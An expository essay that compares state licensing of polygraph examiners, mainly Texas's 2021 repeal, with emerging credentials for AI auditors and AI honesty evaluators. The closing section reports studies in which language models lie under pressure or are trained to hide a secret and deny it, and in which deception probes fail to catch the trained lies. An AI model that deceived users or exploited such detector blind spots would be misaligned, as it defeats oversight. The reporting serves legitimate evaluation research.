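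However, that study was very small, and Horvath's 1974 study did not find the same benefit. If training makes little difference to accuracy, even a small increase in testing would lead to more false accusations. Licensing could still help, because it lets the state stop examiners who bully people or falsify reports.

A state can both license examiners and limit the tests. Zafran and Stickle proposed banning employers from requesting polygraph tests at all, with criminal penalties and a right for employees to sue for double their lost wages. Congress adopted a weaker version three years after their article appeared. The law kept the state license as a condition for many of the private tests it still allowed, and left public employers free to test their staff.

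## What happened when Texas ended its license

Texas licensed polygraph examiners under a 1965 law and stopped on September 1, 2021. Police departments and parole officers kept using the test, so the repeal offers some evidence of how much the test's authority depended on the license. State officials had reviewed the license in 2008 and 2020, finding similar problems each time but reaching opposite conclusions about what to do.

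### The 2008 review and the 2009 transfer

In 1981 the Legislature placed the licensing board inside the Department of Public Safety, the state police agency. The board had four polygraph examiners and three members of the public, whereas all voting members of Alabama's board are examiners. The public members did not prevent conflicts of interest, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Report* (2009), which includes its staff's 2008 review.

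From 2001, the board's rules required polygraph schools to be accredited by the American Polygraph Association. In August 2003, a private school owned by a board member lost its accreditation. In 2006, the board changed the rules so that it could approve schools without this accreditation, explaining that requiring outside accreditation might "limit proprietorship". The school's owner, by then the board's presiding officer, voted to propose the change but voted "present" when the board adopted it.

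Board members could also grade the licensing examinations of their own interns, and a member who owned a school could grade those of its graduates. From 2003 to 2006, a rule barred members from sponsoring interns, but the board dropped it after a member, who later became presiding officer, sued over it.

The examination had a written part, a part in which candidates drafted tests for hypothetical cases, and an interview about tests they had given. Graders had a checklist for the last two parts but no scoring guidelines. While the board's executive officer graded the hypothetical cases, more than 90 percent of candidates usually passed. In August 2007 the board members took over the grading and failed 11 of 13 candidates, and their scores for the same candidate sometimes differed widely. The candidates had probably not become that much worse, so the results depended heavily on who was grading.

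The Department of Public Safety also had a conflict of interest, because it ran a polygraph school and housed the board that licensed the school's graduates. The department asked the board for documents about the August 2007 examination and still had not received them after more than four months. The state's attorney general later ruled that the board had violated the public records law.

The board had disciplined two examiners in ten years. It revoked one's license after a felony conviction and suspended the other's for working with an expired license. Neither case involved how the examiner conducted tests. In fiscal year 2008 the board received ten complaints within its authority and dismissed them all, according to the Senate Research Center (2009).

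The sunset staff did not evaluate whether polygraph tests work. They concluded that Texas still needed to regulate examiners because someone could lose a job or their freedom because of a test, and because many people told them that one of the test's main purposes was to pressure guilty people into confessing. They recommended moving licensing to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, where a commission of non-examiners would make the final decisions and examiners would only advise. The board objected that the commission could ignore technical advice, but the Legislature made the transfer in 2009.

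### The 2020 case for repeal

Before the next review, the Legislature added stricter questions for judging licenses, including whether private certification or accreditation could achieve the same purpose. The need for a license now had to be proven. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Staff Report with Final Results* (2021) includes the staff's June 2020 recommendation to end the polygraph license.

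Texas had 262 licensees, including trainees. The licensing department had received 104 complaints about polygraph examiners over about ten years and had taken one formal disciplinary action. More than 80 percent of the people who complained had taken a polygraph test, and most of them were unhappy with the result.

The department investigated a complaint only if the person alleged that the examiner had broken a professional or ethical standard, so an unwelcome result was not enough. Of the complaints it investigated, 65 percent alleged an incorrect or unfair examination. Misconduct in an examination was very hard to prove, because a polygraph test can give a false positive even when the examiner does nothing wrong. The other complaints concerned matters such as payment, criminal records and unlicensed work, which were easier to settle.

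Licensing let Texas enforce rules for how tests were given, but it gave the state no way to correct a wrong result. If a truthful applicant to a police department failed a test that followed every rule, the state had no one to punish, even though the applicant might have missed out on the job.

Complaints are therefore a poor measure of errors. The Department of Public Safety said that Texas examiners gave "tens of thousands of tests". If they gave 20,000 a year and wrongly accused a truthful person in only 1 percent of them, they would make 200 such errors a year. The licensing department received about ten complaints a year on all subjects.

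The transfer removed the old board's conflicts of interest, but formal discipline remained as rare as before. The complaint records cannot show whether this was because few examiners misbehaved or because the uncertainty of the test protected those who did.

The 2008 staff had thought that doubts about the test did not rule out a license, because a doubtful test with serious consequences called for some oversight. The 2020 staff thought the license could not offer "true recourse" because of the test's errors. Both arguments are reasonable, since people could need protection that this license did not provide.

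The 2020 staff also called the law outdated. Its definition of a polygraph covered heart activity and breathing but left out skin conductance, which examiners had measured for decades. The staff added that licensed examiners could not use newer lie detectors, while anyone else could use them without state oversight. The second part of that claim is doubtful, because the statute, as reproduced by Justia, barred unlicensed people from using any instrument to detect deception for pay or for law enforcement. The state may not have enforced this ban against operators of other devices.

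### Private credentials as the substitute

The staff expected other credentials to replace the license, naming those of the American Polygraph Association, the American Association of Police Polygraphists and the National Polygraph Association. Ten of the 25 licensing states already recognized standards from one of the first two groups in their statutes or rules. More than 73 percent of Texas examiners were also active or retired police officers, who had gone through a separate state licensing process with a background check.

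Texas also had a roster of examiners for testing convicted sex offenders, that of the Joint Polygraph Committee on Offender Testing. The state's parole division had contracts with 37 examiners and checked the roster when an offender chose an examiner without a contract. Probation departments kept their own lists. If they had trouble with an examiner, they usually ended the contract or removed the examiner from the list without telling the state regulator.

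This is good evidence that the license duplicated other checks on training and character, but not that any of those checks measured accuracy. An accredited school does not have to count its graduates' errors, and a police officer's license does not cover reading polygraph charts. The substitutes the staff found had the same main weakness as the license, which did not measure examiners' accuracy either.

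### The case for keeping the license

Steven McCraw, the director of the Texas Department of Public Safety, defended the license in a December 2020 letter to the sunset commission. He argued that few complaints arose because the state kept incompetent people out. The combined passing rate on the licensing examination was 41.3 percent in 2017, 52.8 in 2018 and 53.9 in 2019. He warned that without the license, improperly trained or incompetent examiners would "flood Texas".

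The examination kept some people out. McCraw gave no counts, but the rates would fit about 50 attempts a year, with around 25 failures. For example, 19 passes in 46 attempts would give the 2017 rate of 41.3 percent. If each failure had been a different person who then found work as an examiner, the profession would have grown by about a tenth each year. Over several years that would be a considerable number, though not a huge one, and some of the people who failed may have passed on a later attempt.

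It is harder to know whether the people who failed would have made worse examiners. In Alabama, 32 of 33 candidates passed over four years, and in Texas the pass rate once fell from above 90 percent to 15 percent when different people graded the exam. To show that its exam selected accurate examiners, Texas would have needed to compare candidates' scores with their later errors.

The Texas Association of Polygraph Examiners made a better argument about the proposed substitutes. Its president, Clayton Wood, wrote that examiners frequently violated the joint committee's guidelines on testing sex offenders because nobody had the authority to enforce them. Wood had an interest in keeping the license and gave no figures, but the claim is more believable because it reflected badly on Wood's own profession. A probation department can drop an examiner who breaks the guidelines, but only if it finds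 out, and the examiner can then look for work elsewhere.

Wood also thought that competition drives out examiners who make wrong calls, but that without minimum standards there would be far more such examiners. Competition can drive them out only if clients find out which calls were wrong, and they often cannot.

Examiners had heard that their program brought in too little money to justify keeping it, and Wood offered to pay higher fees. But cost does not seem to have been the main issue. The polygraph license and three minor licenses in boxing and other combat sports together raised $98,425 a year, and ending them would save an estimated $62,220.

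### Repeal by House Bill 1560

According to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2021), Wood testified against House Bill 1560 at a Senate hearing in May 2021, as did Bobby Rachel of the state's other examiners' association. Joseph McCarthy, a private examiner who had supported the transfer to the licensing department in 2008, also testified against it. Two free-market groups registered in favor of the bill, which also made large changes to the regulation of barbers and driving schools.

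The staff had listed the polygraph license among 15 that were not needed to protect the public. Of those 15, the Legislature eliminated only the polygraph license and the three in combat sports, and kept others, such as those for auctioneers and dog breeders. It also kept the license for weather modification, or cloud seeding, although Texas had only six licensed cloud seeders and the staff had noted that the state did not assess whether the projects worked. Wood had complained that polygraph examiners were a small group with less influence than barbers or auctioneers, but the survival of the cloud seeding license shows that size cannot be the whole explanation.

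### What Texas required afterward

The repeal ended the state's licensing examination and its power to discipline examiners, but left in place the rules that required people to take the test. The Department of Public Safety must still give a polygraph test to everyone it is about to commission as a police officer. Under the Texas Legislature's *Tex. Gov't Code § 411.0074*, the examiner must be one of the department's own commissioned officers or have two years' experience of testing job applicants for a police agency. The department's polygraph school also continued to prepare for new students, and its application form was revised in the month the license ended (Texas Department of Public Safety, 2021).

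The Texas Legislature partly reversed course with *S.B. No. 2180* (2025). The law directs the Texas Commission on Law Enforcement, which licenses police officers, to certify officers who give polygraph tests in criminal investigations or to applicants for police jobs. Officers must complete an approved course and pass an examination, but they do not have to comply until January 1, 2027. The law calls this a certification, but it works as a license for those officers because they may not give such tests without it.

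| Who takes the test | What the state required of examiners after September 2021 | Change from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants to the Department of Public Safety | A commission from the department, or two years' experience | Certification for examiners who are police officers |
| Applicants to other police agencies | No state credential | Certification for examiners who are police officers |
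| Criminal suspects | No state credential | Certification for examiners who are police officers |
| Convicted sex offenders | The joint committee's guidelines and roster, where a program uses them | None |
| Employees of private companies | No state credential; federal rules still apply | None |

The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 and the House 136 to 9. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) says that the lack of a uniform standard had raised concerns about accuracy and reliability, and that certification would improve the tests' "credibility and effectiveness". It cites no count of errors, rise in complaints or example of an incompetent examiner. The bill's supporters would have had good reason to mention the flood that McCraw predicted if it had arrived.

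The new examination must test an officer's "knowledge of investigative polygraphy". Like Alabama's, it does not have to include charts from cases where the truth is known, so it could make police polygraph tests more credible without making them more accurate.

The sponsors at first also wanted to cover officers who test convicted sex offenders. A Senate committee removed that part because it regarded those tests as treatment, not police work. It pointed to the joint committee's guidelines, which Wood had described as often broken.

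Some guides are still out of date. In June 2025, a J. J. Keller (2025) compliance guide for employers still stated that Texas examiners needed a license from the Polygraph Examiners Board, which the Legislature had abolished in 2009. An employer who relied on the guide would wrongly expect the protection of state licensing.

No statewide count of polygraph tests appears to exist from before or after the repeal. The complaint record ended with the license because the licensing department no longer regulated examiners. Offenders can still complain to parole and probation departments, but those complaints would not be comparable with the earlier 104 complaints.

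### Oklahoma and the states without a license

Oklahoma had a similar debate shortly before Texas. Its polygraph board was due to expire on July 1, 2020, unless the legislature extended it. The 1889 Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for letting the board lapse, according to CapitolBeatOK's *Time to Stop Licensing Polygraph Examiners, 1889 Institute Says*. Oklahoma required examiners to have a college degree in any subject and complete an accredited polygraph course, and the nearest course was in San Antonio. The institute concluded that the license mainly protected examiners from competition.

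The institute's objections to the entry requirements are fair, but it overstated its case against the test. It quoted the US Supreme Court as putting the polygraph's accuracy at little better than a coin toss, but in *Scheffer* the Court was describing a disagreement among researchers, some of whom had found the test accurate. The institute also claimed that federal law bans the polygraph in hiring, but the ban exempts government employers, who are among the test's main users.

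The American Polygraph Association's *State Licensing Boards & Associations* (2024) still listed an Oklahoma board in March 2024. This is weak evidence that the board survived, because the same page listed the Texas board even though Texas had ended its license.

The Association lists 21 states with no license requirement, including California, Florida, New York, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Georgia. Florida and Georgia began licensing examiners in the late 1960s and later stopped. California and New York did not license them in 1977, when Romig surveyed the states.

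Polygraph testing has continued in states that don't license examiners. California, for example, has an accredited polygraph school and an active examiners' association. Colorado doesn't license examiners either, but its sex offender program requires a diploma from an accredited school for full approval, which gives the diploma much of the force of a license.

### How much authority depended on the license

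Texas and these other states provide fairly good evidence that police and offender programs can rely on the polygraph without a state license. In Texas, the requirement to take a test came from other laws and from the terms of parole or probation, which remained in force after the license ended. Courts already placed little trust in the polygraph while the license existed and generally excluded its results. An earlier version of the licensing law, reproduced by Justia, stated that it did not make results admissible.

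After the repeal, examiners still had their diplomas, their memberships and, in many cases, their police badges. Agencies might have been less willing to rely on someone with none of these. The 2025 law suggests that legislators still thought a state credential would make the test more believable, at least when police officers gave it.

Four years was a short time in which to see whether the repeal made testing less accurate. Most examiners working in Texas in September 2021 had already met the state's requirements. The old board issued only 16 new licenses in 2007, compared with 227 renewals. If about 16 people a year entered the field after the repeal, about 64 would have joined by September 2025, roughly a quarter of the profession.

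Researchers could separate the effect of the repeal from national changes, such as the pandemic's disruption of police hiring, by comparing test numbers and failure rates before and after 2021 in Texas and in a state that kept its license. To measure accuracy, they could have new examiners in both states score the same charts from people known to have lied or told the truth. Comparing new Texas examiners with formerly licensed ones would be less fair, because the formerly licensed examiners would also have several more years of experience.

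## Who accredits AI auditors

Texas police agencies kept giving polygraph tests after the state license ended because other laws still called for them. Illinois has likewise created demand for AI audits without creating a credential for auditors. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, the largest AI developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Illinois is the first US state to require this, according to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

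Some bodies already issue credentials for AI auditors, and others plan to. Like polygraph credentials, these mostly cover training, independence and procedure. No scheme now in force appears to require anyone to measure how often an auditor's findings are right.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

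The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on this framework, including the requirement to follow it. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, for example whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority.

This audit is fairly modest. *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the law but points out that the auditor does not judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer could promise to run a weak test on every new model, do so, and pass. The center adds that some developers' current promises are too vague to audit, such as that a company "may" consult outside experts.

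The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most advanced ones. It names no accreditor, course or examination, and does not specify who judges competence. A firm that once hired an AI safety specialist for a single project might qualify.

The rules on independence are clearer. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The developer has a reason to prefer an auditor who is unlikely to find violations of its framework, because it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

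The auditor must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a copy, and may remove trade secrets and security details from it. Outsiders can see how the auditor worked, but the redactions could make the conclusions hard to check.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start looking for auditors now because few are likely to qualify at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

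### The international standard for certifiers

Many of the credentials available to AI auditors in 2026 relate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for AI management systems. An AI management system consists of the policies, roles and risk controls an organization uses for its AI. Private certification bodies audit organizations against the standard and certify those that meet it.

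In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that certify companies. National accreditation bodies use it to decide which of these certifiers to approve.

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) has stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the Illinois law. Under the draft, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. The Illinois law bans financial interests but has no explicit rule on consulting.

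The draft also requires certifiers to carry insurance or an equivalent, and to define what their staff must know about AI, the relevant law and each client's business. An audit team can meet the knowledge requirements jointly, which is sensible because few people know all three subjects well.

ISO (2025) describes the standard as a way to make audits consistent and credible. Fourteen of its 31 pages are annexes on how long an audit should take, with worked examples. None of its section headings refers to measuring how often auditors reach the right conclusion.

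The standard has sections on complaints and appeals, which could reveal some mistakes. However, a company that wrongly receives a certificate has no reason to complain, just as a liar who passes a polygraph test has none. Accreditors may also watch a certifier's staff conduct an audit. An experienced observer could spot careless work, but usually would not know in advance what the auditors should find.

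Much of an accreditor's work is checking documents. NABCB, India's accreditor of certification bodies, has a form for this in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier lists its documents and fills in one column of a checklist, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest.

Canada began accrediting certifiers before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reports that the Standards Council of Canada used a draft of the standard to approve its first certifier, MHM Advisory. The council had run a pilot that assessed organizations' management systems as well as individual AI products. It used the results to tighten the requirements for the evidence auditors must collect and to clarify what auditors need to know.

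The pilot also showed that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. The council concluded that riskier uses of AI need additional schemes with criteria an auditor can test, as food safety programs have. The council learned what was missing by trying the system out, which supports starting early. The finding also suggests that a general certificate is limited in what it can show about riskier uses.

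In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier to have approval from the American, British and Dutch accreditors. ANAB, the American accreditor, lists ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. If the other two apply the same standard, readers may learn little more about BSI's audits from three approvals than from one, much as with the three accreditations that the Texas police polygraph school advertised.

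### Certificates for individual auditors

Private companies also certify individuals. In August 2026 the UK's national accreditor, UKAS, accredited the certificates that PECB (2026) offers to people who audit or set up AI management systems. A rival company, TRECCERT, has ANAB accreditation for similar certificates. TRECCERT says the accreditation covers the quality and security of its examinations, and that certificate holders must recertify to show they are still competent.

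An employer can reasonably use such a certificate to find someone who knows the standard. But the accreditor checks the company's examinations, not the audits that certificate holders later do. Knowing how to audit a management system is also different from knowing how to test a model. An auditor could correctly confirm that a developer reviews its risks every quarter without being able to tell whether those reviews miss a dangerous ability.

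### A proposal modeled on accounting

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for auditors of advanced AI. It proposes that auditors see confidential information about a developer's models, security and decisions, and that they examine the whole company as well as its products.

The proposed accreditation program would have a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, information security or alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended). Organizations could earn accreditation based on their credentialed staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, which would help them gain experience. The program could also train academic researchers, many of whom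 already have the technical skills.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, so that auditors do not answer only to each other. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or revoke their credentials. A government would have final approval over its standards.

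The accrediting body would need protection from influence by the industries it oversees and by any one government. Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding, public rules on conflicts of interest, and a board with many members from outside both AI and auditing. More than one government could have the power to appoint and remove board members.

Brundage and colleagues also want limits on individual auditors. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in a company they audit, and people who move between AI companies and audit firms should normally wait before working on related audits. They accept that strict rules could exclude too many of the few qualified experts, so they would, for example, let a recent employee of an AI company do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead.

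Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became common. Polygraph school owners who helped set standards for their own schools had a similar conflict of interest. In both fields, the people with an interest are among those who know the subject best, which is a good reason to want outsiders on the board.

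The proposal focuses more on the quality of findings than the other schemes do. It calls for auditors to make sure that their tests measure what they are supposed to and reflect how people use the system. It also suggests checking auditors by seeing whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and by having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access.

Both would catch careless or biased work, but they mainly measure reliability. Suppose a developer switches off a safeguard and leaves the change out of the records it gives to auditors. Two competent auditors could read those records, agree completely, and both be wrong to approve the developer.

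Brundage and colleagues recognize that missing information is a serious problem. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels impossible for now and recommend research to make them feasible. In the meantime, they suggest rewarding whistleblowers who reveal what a developer has hidden.

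### Plans in the UK, the EU and California

In September 2025 the UK government published a plan to develop a profession of independent AI assurance, its term for work such as testing and auditing AI systems. It intended to bring organizations together to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a framework of the skills practitioners need. These would be steps toward certifying or registering individuals.

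Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities designate outside assessors called notified bodies, which must be independent of the companies they assess, employ competent staff and carry liability insurance. Notified bodies examine some high-risk AI systems before sale, including AI in certain products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Companies may assess most other high-risk systems themselves, including those used in hiring.

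The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) write in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that the Act offers little guidance on where in a system an audit should take place, who should take part and what they should evaluate.

Some American proposals would have a state approve private groups, often called independent verification organizations, to vouch for AI developers. One such bill, California's SB 813, would originally have given developers approved by these groups some protection from lawsuits. It stalled in the state Senate in 2025.

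Legal protection for audited developers would make the choice of auditor matter much more. A developer with a certificate from a lenient auditor might avoid paying for harm that a stricter auditor would have helped to prevent. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

| Scheme | Who grants the credential | What the auditor must show | Whether anyone measures how often findings are right |
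|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Nobody; the developer chooses an auditor | Competence, and no financial interest in the developer | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42006, in use | National accreditation bodies | Staff knowledge, impartiality, insurance and procedures | No section on it |
| Private certificates for individuals, in use | Companies such as PECB and TRECCERT | Knowledge of the standard and continued competence | Accreditation covers the certifier, not later audits |
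| Frontier auditor program, proposed | A new program, with an oversight body that can revoke credentials | Knowledge of AI, audit methods and ethics, plus optional specialties | Would compare auditors' conclusions and repeat some audits |
| UK assurance profession, planned | Undecided in the 2025 plan | Probably ethics and skills | Undecided in the 2025 plan |
| EU notified bodies, main duties postponed | National authorities | Independence, competence and insurance | Not required |

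### The August 2026 review

Davis and colleagues also examined how researchers describe system integration audits, which look at how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with users and with other systems. An audit of a hospital's diagnostic tool, for example, might check whether patient records reach the model in the right format and how doctors use its advice.

The review, published in August 2026, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that dealt with such audits. Fewer than 5 percent of the 58, or at most two documents, cited an established standard or certification. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. More than half of the documents did not identify the auditor.

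Researchers also disagreed about what to check. The 58 documents described more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, from technical performance to trust. Some researchers claimed to audit a whole system but measured only the model inside it. Davis and colleagues concluded that this work resembled ordinary evaluation more than formal auditing.

The 5 percent figure comes from a document search in November 2024, eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. The researchers also excluded standards from ISO and from IEEE, an engineering association. The figure therefore does not describe the audit market in late 2026. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or discussed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The review is better evidence that researchers had not agreed on audit methods when the accreditors began their work.

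Davis and colleagues cite aviation as a field with mature audits, where outside auditors complete required training and follow detailed standards. But their paper opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. One cause was a software update that had not been adequately reviewed. Aviation's audits may be part of the reason such accidents are rare, but even a well-established credential system can miss a fatal fault.

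### Accrediting early or waiting for better methods

Industry groups opposed SB 315 mainly because of its audit requirement. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that developers could not comply because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. It wanted the state to study whether such audits were feasible before requiring any. CCIA, another trade group, made the same complaint in nearly the same words in its *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic, which the law would probably cover, endorsed the bill.

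NetChoice is right that the field lacks agreed standards. Brundage and colleagues, who want more audits, also write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. The Act nevertheless requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

But NetChoice overstated its case when it called compliance impossible. The Act requires auditors to be competent but doesn't require them to hold a certificate. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms that audit cybersecurity or other kinds of compliance could adapt their methods. The final law also omits some of the vague wording that NetChoice attacked, such as a ban on models that pose "unreasonable" catastrophic risk.

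NetChoice also warned that audits against unclear rules would become "theater" that looks like accountability. The group has an interest in avoiding regulation, but the polygraph's history partly supports this argument. Virginia's commerce department assumed that polygraph testing was reliable partly because the state licensed examiners. A buyer of AI services could make the same mistake about a developer with a clean report from an accredited auditor.

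Early standards can also be hard to change. Brundage and colleagues worry that developers will learn to satisfy the criteria without becoming safer, and that standards revised every few years will lag behind AI systems that change within months. Auditors who have paid for a credential may also resist new tests if they could lose it by failing.

The strongest argument for starting accreditation early concerns auditors' independence. An accreditor can already check whether a lead auditor owns shares in a developer or sells it advice, even without a proven test of AI safety. Auditors who could lose their credentials would also have a reason to resist pressure from the companies that pay them. Illinois developers will have to hire an auditor by 2028, and without a minimum standard some may choose the cheapest or most agreeable firm.

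Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certifier Canada accredited, has warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited competitors. His firm benefits if customers listen, but the concern is reasonable. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the law itself to speed up the development of expertise and methods, and thinks there is enough time to prepare before 2028. Canada's pilot partly supports this view, although checking a management system is easier than checking a frontier model.

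Much of the Illinois audit is also easier to test than a polygraph examination. An oversight body could prepare the records of an imaginary developer and include known violations, such as a skipped safety test or a framework changed without notice. It could then count how many violations an audit firm missed and how many it reported that were not there. Clinical laboratories must similarly analyze samples with known answers. The test would identify firms that miss violations in the records they see, but it would not show how well they detect what a real developer hides from them.

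Waiting makes more sense for specialties such as alignment, because nobody can prepare a reliable answer key for whether a new model would behave dangerously in untested situations. An endorsement would show that an auditor knows the current tests, but customers and legislators could easily take it as evidence that the tests work. An accreditor could begin with independence and checking records, and withhold such endorsements until researchers have measured how often the underlying tests are wrong.

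## Credentials for AI honesty evaluators and the evidence behind the tests

An honesty evaluation tests whether an AI system asserts what it represents as true, not whether its assertions are correct. A chatbot that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is mistaken but honest. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for governing AI systems, suggested a lie detector that would look for mismatches between a system's statements and its beliefs. Researchers have since built several such detectors and measured the error rates of some. The results are too uneven to support a credential certifying that an evaluator's verdicts are reliable, but the missing evidence should be easier to collect than it was for the polygraph.

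### Asking with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what language models say under pressure with what they say when they have no reason to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent.

A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some goal. In one example, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. The model is also asked about the same fact three times in a neutral way, with two indirect questions added for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second language model records which position each answer took, and a program compares them. The benchmark counts an answer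 under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and records evasive answers separately.

The researchers tested 30 models. Among ten leading models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63 percent. Models trained with more computing power were more factually accurate but not more honest. All of these models are now old, so the test's design matters more than their scores.

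The headline score is easy to misread because it is 100 percent minus the lie rate, not the share of honest answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 percent, but no model in the main results gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46 percent of cases. Evasions make up much of the difference.

The automated marking also makes errors. When the researchers marked 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time. After GPT-4o had answered, they also asked it whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 percent of the cases where it had not been evasive.

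It is harder to tell whether the model was trying to deceive anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind gave the secret service scenario to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its answer read like fiction, describing the agent's posture and voice. A model playing a role, like an actor playing a liar, can say false things without trying to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues had tried to leave out obvious role-play, but Smith and colleagues found that most of the Google models they asked rated most types of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the question itself may have made the models more suspicious.

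Companies already rely on the benchmark. According to Smith and colleagues, the AI developer xAI uses it in its risk management framework.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model produces long lists of numbers called activations as it generates text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labeled examples of honest and dishonest answers. The probe scores each new answer, and the evaluator chooses a cutoff above which an answer counts as deceptive. As with the polygraph, a lower cutoff catches more lies but produces more false positives.

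A well-known 2025 probe, named after the testing organization Apollo Research, reportedly detected at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2 percent.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute then tested whether detectors also work on new kinds of lies. They instructed 31 models to lie about trivia for various reasons. They also trained 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. Some of these treated the user as a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender.

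The researchers checked whether the models had absorbed the secret by giving them tasks that required it only indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The newer of the two base models showed the intended assumption in 78 percent of such cases.

The table shows the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50 percent.

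| Detector | What it uses | Models instructed to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | How strongly the model favors yes or no on 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

Two of the three detectors therefore did little or no better than guessing on the trained models. A fourth method, in which another AI model read the reasoning written before each answer, scored 82 percent. But the researchers had kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the secret, which favored this method.

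Several other studies found similar drops. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes separated honest from deceptive answers perfectly on data like their training data. On two new datasets combined, the best probe scored 0.722 on the index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, unless the training data included that kind of lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained language models to spot lies. On new kinds of cases, these models barely beat similar models that had only been given instructions.

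Some results are more encouraging. A probe in *Rift* (2026) trained only on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, but this is an easier test than a change of motive because a translated lie may still be the same kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues also found that all their detectors worked better on more capable models, but they tested this only on models instructed to lie.

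von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, offer one explanation for the failures. In most training data, honest answers also tend to follow instructions and to be the answers a model would most likely give, so a probe may learn to recognize those features instead of honesty. To separate them, the researchers asked models for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared a wrong answer that followed the instruction, "[11]", with a right one that did not, "(13)". They built two more tests of this kind, and each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three. A new probe of their own passed all three, which suggests that better training data can help.

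### Checking an agent's report against its actions

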